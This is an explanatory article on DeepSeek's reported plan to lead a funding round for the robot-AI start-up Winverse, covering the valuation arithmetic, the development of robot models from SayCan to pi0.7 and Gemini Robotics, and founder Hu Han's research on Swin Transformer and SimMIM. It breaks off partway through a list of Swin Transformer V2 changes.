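# DeepSeek's planned investment in the robot AI start-up Winverse

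## The reported deal and the terms needed to read it

Winverse AI is a Chinese company that, by most accounts, develops artificial intelligence for robots. Hu Han, a computer-vision researcher who had led AI teams at the internet company Tencent, founded it in 2026. On 12 October 2026 the news agency Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, had agreed to lead Winverse's first funding round, which would value the company at about $400 million. Winverse was a few months old at the time and had not shown a product.

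DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up the AI company in 2023. It became widely known in early 2025 with its R1 model and released its V4 models in 2026, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). It first took money from outside investors in 2026, and Tencent was among the largest, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and builds its own AI models under the name Hunyuan, so it both backs DeepSeek and competes with it. Hu worked on Hunyuan from January 2025 until resigning in July 2026.

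Bloomberg also named Long-Z as an investor. Long-Z is the investment arm of Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company. Among China's internet giants, Meituan and its affiliates were the most active investors in robotics in the first half of 2026, with stakes in seven companies, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). Because Meituan invests so widely, readers can infer little about any one company from Long-Z's decision to join a round. DeepSeek's decision is more unusual.

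### What Bloomberg reported, and on whose word

Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, whose account Constantin (2026) summarised for the technology site The Next Web in *DeepSeek to back ex-Tencent scientist’s $400mn robot AI lab*. They said the round is worth tens of millions of dollars and would value Winverse at about $400 million after the investment. Long-Z has also committed money. They cautioned that the deal was not final and that the valuation and investors could change. DeepSeek, Long-Z and Hu did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, so nobody had confirmed the terms on the record.

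Chinese outlets carried the story within hours. *DeepSeek大手笔布局机器人AI，领投腾讯前科学家创业公司* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the technology desk of the news site Phoenix, gives the same figures and the same warning that terms may change, and omits the same three details. *梁文锋又要投一家机器人公司* (刘, 2026) and *DeepSeek拟领投前腾讯AI科学家创业项目，Winverse AI估值或达4亿美元* (李, 2026) largely do the same, though 刘 adds that $400 million is about 2.7 billion yuan. All three credit Bloomberg, so their agreement does not independently confirm the terms, which come from the same unnamed people.

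The one partly independent account is *独家丨前腾讯混元技术骨干胡瀚创业新进展*, an exclusive that the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published on 8 October, four days before Bloomberg's report. Several sources told its reporter that Hu planned to raise tens of millions of dollars at a target valuation of several hundred million, with a firm called 远识资本 as financial adviser. Investors who knew the project said that a number of funds had been in touch with Hu over the previous month and kept asking how the company would earn money. Some of them said Hu thought large technology companies, such as DeepSeek, could buy the company's models, an answer they found unusual for a start-up.

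雷峰网's account supports the reported size of the round and the rough valuation, though investors may not pay what the founder is asking. It does not support the claim that DeepSeek is investing, since it mentions DeepSeek only as a possible customer.

Earlier reports about Hu are also consistent with the deal. On 23 July 钛媒体's *腾讯混元多模态理解负责人胡瀚离职创业，原团队或将聚焦世界模型*, which credits the business site 36Kr, reported Hu's resignation; Tencent did not reply to questions. 三言财经's *消息称腾讯混元大模型多模态内容理解负责人胡瀚将离职创业* (2026) added the same day that Hu was already talking to venture capital firms. On the evening of 12 October, 凤凰网科技's *独家｜DeepSeek考虑入局具身智能，梁文锋正密集与相关创业者交流* (2026) reported, citing several sources, that Liang was meeting founders of robot AI companies and weighing whether to build a team or to invest. That makes such an investment more plausible, but Phoenix also cites Bloomberg for the Winverse deal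 itself.

An agreement to lead a funding round may not yet be binding. Investors and founders commonly begin with a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions. Most of its terms do not bind either side until they sign full contracts, and the money moves after that. It is unclear from the public accounts which stage Winverse had reached, though the warning that the valuation might still change suggests an early one.

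Some retellings dropped this caution. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋开始花钱了* (2026), a column that the business site Huxiu republished on 13 October, first describes an agreement to lead the investment but soon treats the investment as complete, calling it the first time DeepSeek had led a seed round. 钛媒体's *梁文锋，又出手了*, an analysis of 15 October, says DeepSeek made the first investment in Hu's company, but ends with a reminder that the deal is not settled. henry (2026), in *梁文锋又投了一个腾讯机器人旧将*, an article for the AI news outlet QbitAI, still described the deal as unsettled on 18 October.

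According to Bloomberg, the deal would be among DeepSeek's largest investments in a start-up, but that ranking is a poor guide to the deal's size because DeepSeek has hardly invested in anyone. A second column on Huxiu (虎嗅网), *梁文锋和Winverse之间，早就搭好了一座桥* (2026), lists only two companies in the public record, Winverse and the robot maker Unitree, whose shares DeepSeek bought when Unitree listed in Shanghai in August.

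### What the $400 million measures

The $400 million in Constantin's headline ("$400mn robot AI lab") is the value that the deal would place on the whole company. DeepSeek would pay, and Winverse would raise, only a fraction of that amount.

Understanding the difference requires four terms from start-up finance. A *seed round* is a start-up's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The *lead investor* negotiates the terms of the round, especially the price, and usually invests the most; other investors then join on much the same terms. The *post-money valuation* is the value placed on the company including the money just invested. The *pre-money valuation* is the post-money valuation minus that money, which is the price the investors put on the company as it was before they invested.

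The share count shows how these fit together. Suppose that Winverse has 35 million shares and that the investors agree to pay $10 for each new one. The existing shares are then worth $350 million, which is the pre-money valuation. The company issues 5 million new shares and receives $50 million for them. There are now 40 million shares at $10, or $400 million in all, and the newcomers hold 5 million of the 40 million, which is 12.5%. The number of shares is invented and drops out of the result:

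new investors' share = round size ÷ post-money valuation

Bloomberg's sources did not give the round's exact size. "Tens of millions" could mean anything from about $20 million to just under $100 million, and the results vary widely across that range.

| Size of the round | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $380 million | $400 million | 5% |
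| $50 million | $350 million | $400 million | 12.5% |
| $90 million | $310 million | $400 million | 22.5% |

A round below $100 million at this valuation would leave Hu and any other existing shareholders with more than three quarters of the company. On these terms DeepSeek would be buying a minority stake, and Winverse would not become its subsidiary.

The calculation assumes that all the money goes into new shares. If an investor bought some existing shares from Hu instead, that part of the money would go to Hu and the pre-money figure would change. The $400 million valuation is approximate, but this affects the investors' share less than the size of the round does. For a $50 million round, they would get 13.2% at a valuation of $380 million and 11.9% at $420 million, a much smaller difference than that between a $20 million round and a $90 million round. The $400 million is the value after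 the investment. If it were the value before, $50 million would buy only 11.1%, because the company would be worth $450 million afterwards.

Another deal from the same year shows how easily the cash raised can be confused with the valuation. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reports that Generalist AI, an American company that also develops AI models for robots, raised $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, including the money raised. In that deal, the $400 million is cash, for which investors received 20% of the company, implying a pre-money valuation of $1.6 billion. Winverse would receive less than a quarter as much cash, at a fifth of the valuation.

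Nobody has published how much of the Winverse round would come from DeepSeek, Long-Z or the other investors, though lead investors usually contribute the largest part. If DeepSeek supplied half of a $20 million round, it would pay $10 million and own 2.5% of Winverse. If it supplied four fifths of a $90 million round, it would pay $72 million and own 18%. Both cases fit what Bloomberg's sources described. The editorial summary above 虎嗅网's column on Liang's spending nevertheless compares the whole "tens of millions" with DeepSeek's own fundraising, as though DeepSeek were paying for the entire round.

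The pre-money figure is the useful one for judging the price because it excludes the cash from the round, which is worth its face value whatever happens to the company. Investors would be paying the remaining $310 million to $380 million for Hu, the team and the plan. Winverse has no revenue, according to the same column. The valuation also multiplies the price of the newest shares by the number of all shares, although start-up investors usually receive preferred shares, which give them a first claim on the proceeds if the company closes or another firm buys it. Ordinary shares are worth somewhat less, so the company is, strictly speaking, worth somewhat less than its valuation.

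### Robot AI and general-purpose AI

Chinese coverage classes the deal as *embodied AI*, which means AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. English-language writers often call this physical AI. The term covers everything from the software that keeps a humanoid robot upright to the software that works out what a robot must do when told to "clear the table".

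The most important distinction for Winverse is between general-purpose models and robot models. A *general-purpose model* is a large model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or DeepSeek's own, trained for many tasks and not specifically to control robots. A *robot model* is trained specifically to control robots. If asked to put a red block in a bowl, a general-purpose model in ordinary use will answer in words, perhaps with a sensible plan. A robot model uses the view from the robot's camera to produce the movements, as numbers that set where the arm goes and when the gripper closes.

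Two other kinds of model come up in connection with Hu. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text, so it can describe the block and the bowl but can't move either. Hu ran Tencent's team for these models, along with a team for robot AI. A *world model* predicts how a scene will change, including in response to an action, such as the gripper pushing the bowl from the left. A robot could use such predictions to try out a movement before making it.

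People who make the case for a company like Winverse usually assume that robots need their own models. 李 writes that the technology must be trained specifically for robots, unlike language models such as ChatGPT, which mainly handle text. Constantin also says that robots need different AI from chatbots to handle real-world tasks, and notes that China already leads in building robot bodies. A year earlier, few would have disputed the need for separate models. By the time the Winverse story broke, general-purpose models had begun to control real robot arms, and it was no longer clear how much of the work would be left to specialists.

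### What is known of Winverse's product

Winverse operates in stealth, meaning it does not tell the public what it is building. Accounts of its plans come from secondhand reports of what Hu has said, from investors and from others in the industry, and they do not quite match.

When Hu left Tencent in late July, Hu named embodied AI and world models as the new company's direction, according to 虎嗅网. In early October, 雷峰网 described its focus as still "multimodal", meaning models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text, and did not mention robots. The Bloomberg story then described it as a robot AI company. According to 李, Winverse wants robots to understand spoken instructions and carry out complicated tasks, rather than only run through preset movements. The database company Dealroom, cited by 钛媒体, similarly describes models that turn an ordinary person's instructions into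 a robot's actions in unfamiliar surroundings.

Several people in the industry gave 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix) a different account for its exclusive. They said Winverse is not strictly an embodied AI company and works on something closer to infrastructure, the underlying software on which others train and run their models, particularly on making models run faster. 凤凰网科技 does not name these people or explain how they know.

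The two descriptions could both be true. A robot runs a *control loop*, a repeated cycle in which it senses, computes and moves, often tens or hundreds of times a second. A large model that takes a full second to answer is too slow for that cycle, so a team that set out to build robot models might well work on speed first. Hu may also have changed course between July and October, or the industry sources may have seen only one part of the project. Hu's own statement is stronger evidence of intent, but the infrastructure account is more recent.

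In QbitAI, henry wrote that Winverse had not made its product plans public, and that it was too early to treat it as a company that makes robot "brains", the software that decides what a robot should do. But 虎嗅网's column on Liang's spending assumes that Winverse makes robot brains, and states that it will build no hardware.

The answer affects the company's value. A maker of robot models has to outperform general-purpose models as those learn to control robots. A company that makes large models run faster could sell to the developers of those models, including DeepSeek, and would gain customers as they moved into robotics.

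## Models trained to control robots, 2022 to 2026

Today's robot models grew out of experiments at Google that used language models to direct a robot. Those models had learned a lot about household tasks from text but had no information about the particular robot or the room it was in. If asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen didn't have one.

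### Choosing from a menu of skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, got round this by limiting the language model to a set list of skills. They listed 551 short skills for a one-armed wheeled robot, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table", and used the more reliable ones. They trained these skills separately, partly by having a network imitate demonstrations and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves through trial and error.

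Their system, SayCan, computes two numbers for every skill on the menu. The language model supplies the probability that the skill is a sensible next step, given the instruction. A separate network looks at the camera image and estimates the chance that the robot would succeed at the skill right now. SayCan multiplies the two and runs the skill with the highest product:

score = P(skill is useful next, given the instruction) × P(skill succeeds, given what the robot sees)

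Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Useful next | Would succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

SayCan sends the robot to look for a sponge, whereas the language model alone would have had it try to pick up one that wasn't there. SayCan then adds the search to the text and repeats the calculation until the best next step is "done".

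The researchers tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and counted an attempt as successful if two of three human judges agreed. SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, planning was almost as accurate, at 81%, but the completion rate dropped to 60%. When Ahn and colleagues removed the estimates of success, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. With a weaker language model, the robot completed 61% of tasks instead of 74%.

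After the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. The method was limited by the robot's skills, which the language model could put in the right order but not improve.

### Movements written as text

A year later, an overlapping group at Google removed the menu. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took vision-language models (VLMs) already trained on images and text from the web, and trained them further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting model takes a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to pick up a can, and answers with a movement. The researchers called this kind of system a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a name that is still used.

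The recordings came from an earlier Google project, which Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) described in *RT-1*. According to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), 13 robots collected more than 130,000 recordings in 17 months, covering over 700 tasks.

A language model produces text as *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. RT-2 produces robot movements in the same way, writing each one as eight whole numbers. For example, one movement for picking up a chocolate bar is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first number is used to signal the end of the task. The next three give the change in the gripper's position along three axes, the following three give its rotation, and the last controls how far the gripper opens.

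RT-2 turns a distance into a number by dividing the range of possible movements into 256 equal bins. With an invented range of −10 cm to +10 cm for each axis, each bin is 20 ÷ 256 = 0.078125 cm wide. A movement of +1 cm lies 11 cm above the bottom of the range, and 11 ÷ 0.078125 = 140.8, so it falls into bin 140, counting from zero. If the robot then moves to the middle of that bin, it travels 0.98 cm. The rounding error never exceeds 0.04 cm. With this range, the numbers 128, 124 and 136 in the chocolate example would shift the gripper by 0.04, −0.27 and 0.66 cm.

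In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on tasks both were trained on, although the largest RT-2 has 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and RT-1 has 35 million. But RT-2 did about twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The best version of RT-2 did more than three times as well as RT-1 on commands that required knowledge from the web, such as moving a can to the person with glasses.

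However, Brohan and colleagues found that web training taught RT-2 no new motions. It only let the model apply skills from the robot recordings to new situations. The recordings were also too few to train a large model by themselves. A version with 5 billion parameters did very poorly when it was not first trained on web material.

The other weakness was speed. The largest RT-2 ran on Google's cloud computers and produced one to three commands a second, while the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five. At two commands a second, a gripper moving at 20 cm a second travels 10 cm between commands. That might be fast enough to push a can across a table, but it is much too slow to catch one that tips over.

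### How a modern VLA works

Later designs often separate understanding the scene from producing the movement. Details differ between companies, but a typical VLA of this kind works as follows:

1. Cameras supply images, sensors supply the current position of the joints, and a person or another program supplies an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. A VLM converts all of this into long lists of numbers that represent the scene and the task.
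3. A smaller network, often called an *action expert*, uses those numbers to generate a *chunk*, a short sequence of upcoming movements covering perhaps a second.
4. A low-level controller, usually conventional software, works through the chunk and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second so that the joints follow it.
5. Before the chunk runs out, the cameras supply new images and the model generates another.

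Chunks let a model control a robot that needs new targets more often than the model can run. Suppose a chunk contains 50 movements, the robot carries out 50 a second, and the model takes a fifth of a second to produce a chunk. The arm then receives a new target every 20 milliseconds, although the model needs to run only about once a second.

The drawback of chunks is that the robot acts on old images. If a cup slips after the cameras have taken their pictures, the arm may keep reaching for where it was. Shorter chunks let the robot react sooner, but the model then has to run more often. The arm must also keep moving while the model computes, and the new chunk may not join smoothly with the old one. As the tutorial *From π0 to π0.7* puts it, "the world refuses to wait for the next token". Some in the industry describe Winverse as a company that makes large models run faster. Such a company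 could shorten the delay from computing without inventing a new kind of robot model.

Many newer VLAs generate movements by *flow matching* instead of writing them as text. The American start-up Physical Intelligence used the method in π0, its first general robot model, which it released in October 2024. The network begins with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a plausible movement. To train it, developers take a demonstrated movement *a*, draw a random number *z*, choose a time *t* between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

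x = (1 − t) × z + t × a

The network receives the mixture *x*, the time *t* and the VLM's representation of the scene. It learns to predict *a* − *z*, the distance and direction from the random number to the demonstrated movement.

If the right movement is 1.0 cm forward and the random number is −0.6, the difference is 1.6. When the trained network controls the robot, it estimates that difference from the scene because it isn't given the right movement. If the estimate is perfect and the network takes four steps of 0.4, the value goes from −0.6 to −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Real estimates are imperfect, so the network makes a new one at each step. It also adjusts the whole chunk at once. A chunk of 50 movements with seven numbers each contains 350 numbers, which a model that works like RT-2 would have to write one after another.

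The random starting point also helps when there is more than one good movement. If half of the demonstrators went around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average movement would drive the gripper into the cup. With flow matching, some starting points lead left and others lead right. A model that outputs tokens can also avoid the collision, because it gives each bin a probability and then picks one.

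Tokens are still in use. In January 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced FAST, a more efficient way of writing movements as tokens, which let it train general robot models five times faster. A month later it published the code and weights (the trained parameters) of π0, along with a version that uses FAST. A robot AI company founded in 2026 and its competitors could therefore all start from a working model.

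### From π0 to π0.7

π0.5, from April 2025, could control a mobile robot as it tidied a kitchen or bedroom that was entirely new to it. In November 2025 came π\*0.6, which used reinforcement learning to improve through its own experience. Physical Intelligence added a memory system in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes.

As of mid-October 2026, Physical Intelligence's newest numbered model was π0.7, from April. *π0.7* (2026) reports that this single model matched or beat the company's specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Earlier VLAs usually needed extra training on each task to do it well.

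More surprisingly, π0.7 used a robot with two heavy industrial arms to fold laundry, although the company had no recordings of that robot doing the task and had collected its T-shirt demonstrations on a much smaller one. The two robots differ so much in size and shape that π0.7 could not simply repeat the recorded movements. It succeeded as often as expert operators who were steering the heavy arms through the task for the first time. These operators had recorded the original demonstrations and had an average of 375 hours of practice at steering robots. Their experience made them a demanding standard, though the company chose the task and ran the comparison itself.

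On 13 October 2026, the day after Bloomberg's story about Winverse, Physical Intelligence announced a test version of a service that lets other companies use its models. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, use them to train the models further, and run the resulting models from the cloud. A start-up that wants to sell models to robot makers would have to compete with that service.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

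A VLA that must act within a fraction of a second has little time to work out the steps of a task, such as boiling water before making tea. One variant of RT-2 used a single model to both plan and act, writing a short plan in words before each movement. Physical Intelligence and Google now use a slow planner to break the request into steps and a fast VLA to carry out each one. SayCan similarly separated planning from movement, but its planner could only choose from a fixed list of skills, whereas the newer planners can describe steps in free-form text.

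Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"), is a VLM. It watches the room, hands each step to the VLA and tries again if a step fails. It can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a robot's reasoning has to keep up with the physical world.

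An experiment with an air fryer shows how much a robot's performance can depend on the planner. Physical Intelligence had π0.7 try to load a sweet potato into the fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. A search of the training data found only two of the company's own recordings of a robot with an air fryer, plus some material in a public dataset. When told only to do the task, the robot completed part of it after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained the planner on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the task without help.

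So the VLA could already make most of the necessary movements, but it lacked the list of steps. General-purpose models are good at producing such lists. A better planner might therefore improve the same VLA's results, which would help a company that makes VLAs and hurt one that mainly makes planners.

Hu Han named world models as one of Winverse's directions. A world model can let a robot predict the result of a movement before making it. Developers can also use one to train a robot model, which tries thousands of movements and learns from the predicted results without wearing out a real arm.

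π0.7 uses a small world model in yet another way. The world model draws a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step, and the VLA moves the robot to match it. "Put the towel on the shelf" leaves open where on the shelf and which way round, and a picture settles both.

Long predictions are prone to error because each step builds on the last. If every step had a 2% chance of going wrong, only 36% of 50-step predictions would be right throughout. A robot can limit these errors by predicting a short way ahead, acting, and then looking again.

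### Gemini Robotics, from the laboratory to a car factory

Google introduced Gemini Robotics, a VLA built on its Gemini models, in March 2025. In September, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), released version 1.5, which paired the VLA with a planner and could apply skills learned on one type of robot to another.

Gemini Robotics 2 followed on 30 July 2026. It could control a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions had moved only the upper body, for work at a table. When told to put a watering can into a bin on a bottom shelf, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 walked to the table, picked up the can, stepped over to the shelves and put it in the bin. With a five-fingered hand, it could tie knots and seal a plastic bag. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

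Google DeepMind released version 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it Google's most capable VLA. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the model was tested on more than 200 real-world tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline's, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are presumably relative, so a 100% gain would raise a success rate of 40% to 80%.

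Google also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in containers. The planner kept track of the job while the VLA moved the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly and that its performance dropped little on the real line, according to 科创板日报, a Chinese financial newspaper.

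The 96% success rate is hard to interpret. Google described the trial as a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts it involved, how long they took or whether the robots kept pace with the line. If there were 25 attempts and one failure, the true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to almost 100%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would be roughly 95% to 97%. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is a single bracket, a robot with a 96% success rate would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two thirds of the time.

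In the same announcement, Google published a test of whether people can trick robot AI into unsafe behaviour with requests that look normal. Its general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of these attempts, against 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a specialised robot planner. 凤凰网科技 points out that the 99.5% figure is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon's lead is in judging requests and does not show how well a model moves an arm.

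### Where the data comes from

Language models learn from text already on the web, but somebody has to make each robot demonstration, usually by steering the robot through the task by hand or remote control. The 13 robots that collected data for RT-1 and RT-2 each produced about 20 recordings a day over 17 months. In 2023, Brohan and colleagues thought robot data was unlikely to match the scale of web data in the near future.

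Recordings from different robots are hard to pool because each recording depends partly on the machine that made it. The recorded numbers that bring a small arm to the edge of a T-shirt would send a larger arm somewhere else. Robots also differ in their camera positions, grippers and joints. Physical Intelligence found that simply merging data from different robots, human videos and robots' own earlier attempts did not give good results.

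Labelling the training data worked for π0.7. Each recording could carry a note of the type of control, the speed and the quality of the performance. The model can then learn from a slow, clumsy attempt what such work looks like, and a user can ask for fast, high-quality work instead. Without the labels, the model might copy the clumsiness. The labels let developers use recordings they would otherwise have thrown away, including those from trials of older models.

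Developers have also cut the amount of data needed for each new robot. Parada reports that the smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This depends on earlier training with much more data from other robots.

Researchers disagree about whether more robot data will bring the steady gains that more text brought to language models. Those gains roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the model's error by a similar percentage. If the error is proportional to D^−0.1, where D is the amount of data, each tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 21%. Language model developers could estimate in advance how much a bigger dataset would reduce the error. The cost of data rises faster for robots, because collecting ten times as many recordings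 at RT-1's pace would have taken 130 robots the same 17 months.

The laundry experiment supports the optimists' view, since π0.7 combined skills from varied data to do something no recording showed. So does Physical Intelligence's claim, from December 2025, that as robot models scale up, they become able to learn from videos of people. If that holds, developers could use far more data than robots can produce.

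The test results for Gemini Robotics 1.5 give more support to the doubters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports the model's progress score, which credits partly finished tasks, under five conditions. The model scored 0.83 in situations like those in its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with reworded or otherwise unfamiliar instructions, 0.70 on new tasks, and 0.54 when the task called for unfamiliar movements. It beat its predecessors in every category. But two years after RT-2, new movements, which models are least able to learn from web data, were still the hardest thing to generalise to.

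None of these experiments settles the question, because none isolates the effect of the amount of data. Isolating it would require training the same model on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of recordings and testing each version on the same unfamiliar tasks. π0.7 differed from its predecessors in its data, its labels and its use of a world model, so its gains can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

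If steady gains come mainly from robot recordings, companies that already have fleets of robots and years of data have an advantage over a company as young as Winverse. If labels, human videos and better planners can replace much of that data, a small team has a better chance of catching up, but so do the developers of general-purpose models.

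## Hu Han's research, from image recognition to robot models

Winverse has shown no product and has no revenue, so its valuation depends heavily on what investors think of Hu Han. Hu spent most of the past decade on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, and began working on robots only at Tencent.

Hu Han publishes as Han Hu, in Western name order, and several other scientists share that name. The computer science bibliography dblp lists this researcher as *Han Hu 0001*, with a 2014 doctorate from Tsinghua University's automation department and a later post at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. ML Anthology's entry *Hu, Han* lists 101 publications, but they belong to several different people.

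An older version of Hu's homepage covers the years before Tencent. Hu earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2008 and stayed for a doctorate, with six months at the University of Pennsylvania in between. Hu's doctoral thesis won an award from China's national AI association. Hu then worked at Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning and moved to Microsoft in December 2016, where Hu eventually became a principal researcher and research manager.

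Hu's early papers at Microsoft were about object detection, which means finding the objects in a picture and drawing a box around each. The papers used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. These networks had dominated computer vision for years, and Hu became well known for helping to replace them.

### Swin Transformer

Language models use a design called the *Transformer*. Its central operation, *attention*, compares every token in a text with every other token to calculate how much each should influence the rest. In 2020 researchers at Google applied the same design to images with the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and treats them like words.

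Halving the width of the patches gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs to compare. ViT therefore used fairly large patches, which were good enough for naming the main object in a photograph but too coarse for tracing the outline of a small one.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, found a cheaper arrangement. Their network works as follows:

1. It cuts the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a grid of 56 × 56 patches.
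2. It groups the patches into windows of 7 × 7 and compares each patch only with the others in its window.
3. In the next layer, it shifts all the windows by three patches across and three down, so that the new windows straddle the old borders. Information can then pass from one window to its neighbours.
4. After several layers, it merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one, which gives a coarser map of the image, and repeats the process.

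The paper gives a formula for the cost of each kind of attention. For a grid of *h* × *w* patches, each described by *C* numbers, and windows of *M* × *M* patches:

attention over the whole image = 4hwC² + 2(hw)²C

attention within windows = 4hwC² + 2M²hwC

The first term is the same in both. It covers the work of preparing each patch for comparison and processing the result. The second term covers the comparisons themselves. The smallest Swin network uses *C* = 96 in its first stage, so for a 56 × 56 grid and 7 × 7 windows the number of operations is:

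| | Whole image | 7 × 7 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and processing patches | 116 million | 116 million |
| Comparing patches | 1,888 million | 29.5 million |
| Total | 2,004 million | 145 million |

Using windows cuts the comparison term 64-fold, because the grid holds 3,136 patches and a window holds only 49. The total falls about 14-fold, because windows don't reduce the other term. The reduction is greater for larger images, because doubling both width and height multiplies the comparison term by 16 for the whole-image method but by only 4 for windows.

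Merging makes up for the narrow view by shrinking the grid from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, then 14 × 14, then 7 × 7, at which point one window covers the whole picture. The early layers can pick out fine detail, and the last ones can relate opposite corners.

To see how much the shifting mattered, Liu and colleagues trained a version with fixed windows. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photograph, fell from 81.3% to 80.2%. The score on COCO, a test of object detection, fell further, from 50.5 to 47.7 out of 100. They also tried the more obvious alternative, which slides a separate window around every patch. It was about as accurate but slower. Even an optimised version processed only 488 images a second, against 755 for the shifted windows, which suit the way graphics chips read memory.

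The largest Swin network reached 87.3% on ImageNet. It beat the previous best results by 2.7 points on COCO and by 3.2 on ADE20K, which tests the labelling of every pixel. The paper won the Marr Prize, the best paper award at the 2021 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). Hu was the paper's contact person and one of four authors, out of eight, who contributed equally. According to 虎嗅网's column on the DeepSeek connection, Hu wrote on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that the prize belonged to everyone who had helped bring Transformers into vision.

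### Larger models with fewer labels

Vision networks at the time learned mostly from photographs that people had labelled, and bigger networks needed more of them. In *SimMIM*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks on unlabelled pictures, hiding parts of each one and having the network fill them in. Language models already learned in a similar way from sentences with missing words. Zhenda Xie, then a long-term intern at Microsoft, was the first author and Hu the last.

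In the standard setting, SimMIM divides a picture of 192 × 192 pixels into 36 squares and hides about 22 of them at random. The network predicts the red, green and blue values of every hidden pixel, and training reduces the average gap between the predicted and true values:

error = (sum of |predicted value − true value| over the hidden pixels) ÷ (number of hidden values)

Afterwards, the researchers train the network further on labelled pictures for the task they care about.

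Neighbouring pixels look alike, so if the hidden squares are small, the network can do well by copying the colours next to them, and it learns little about objects. With squares 32 pixels wide, accuracy on ImageNet stayed between 82.7% and 83.0% whether Xie and colleagues hid 10% of the picture or 70%. With squares 8 pixels wide, they had to hide about 80% to reach even 82.4%. Text is less repetitive, and language researchers usually hid only 15% of the words.

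Other groups had used more elaborate methods, such as converting patches into a vocabulary of visual symbols, but Xie and colleagues found these unnecessary. They also tried a larger network for the last step, drawing the missing pixels. Training took 2.3 times as much computation and accuracy was slightly lower, so a network that fills in pictures better does not necessarily recognise objects better.

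SimMIM somewhat resembles the world models Hu named as a direction for Winverse, since both involve predicting something the model has not been shown. But SimMIM works on still pictures, and predicting how a scene will change is much harder.

Hu led the next project, a bigger version of Swin. Like most deep networks, Swin passes its data along a *residual connection*, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Swin Transformer V2* that this total grew out of control in larger networks. In one version, the values in some layers were about 10,000 times as large as in others. A version with 658 million parameters could not finish training.

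For example, suppose each layer adds an output half as large as the running total. The total then grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, and after 24 layers it is almost 17,000 times its original size. If the network instead rescales each output to a size of 1 before adding it, a total that starts at 1 can't exceed 25.

Liu and colleagues adopted that rescaling, along with two other changes:

- **Bounded comparisons.** The original network compared two patches with a calculation whose result could be arbitrarily large, and a few pairs came to dominate. V2 uses the cosine of the angle between the two patches' lists of numbers, which always lies between −1 and 1, and then multiplies it by an adjustable factor.
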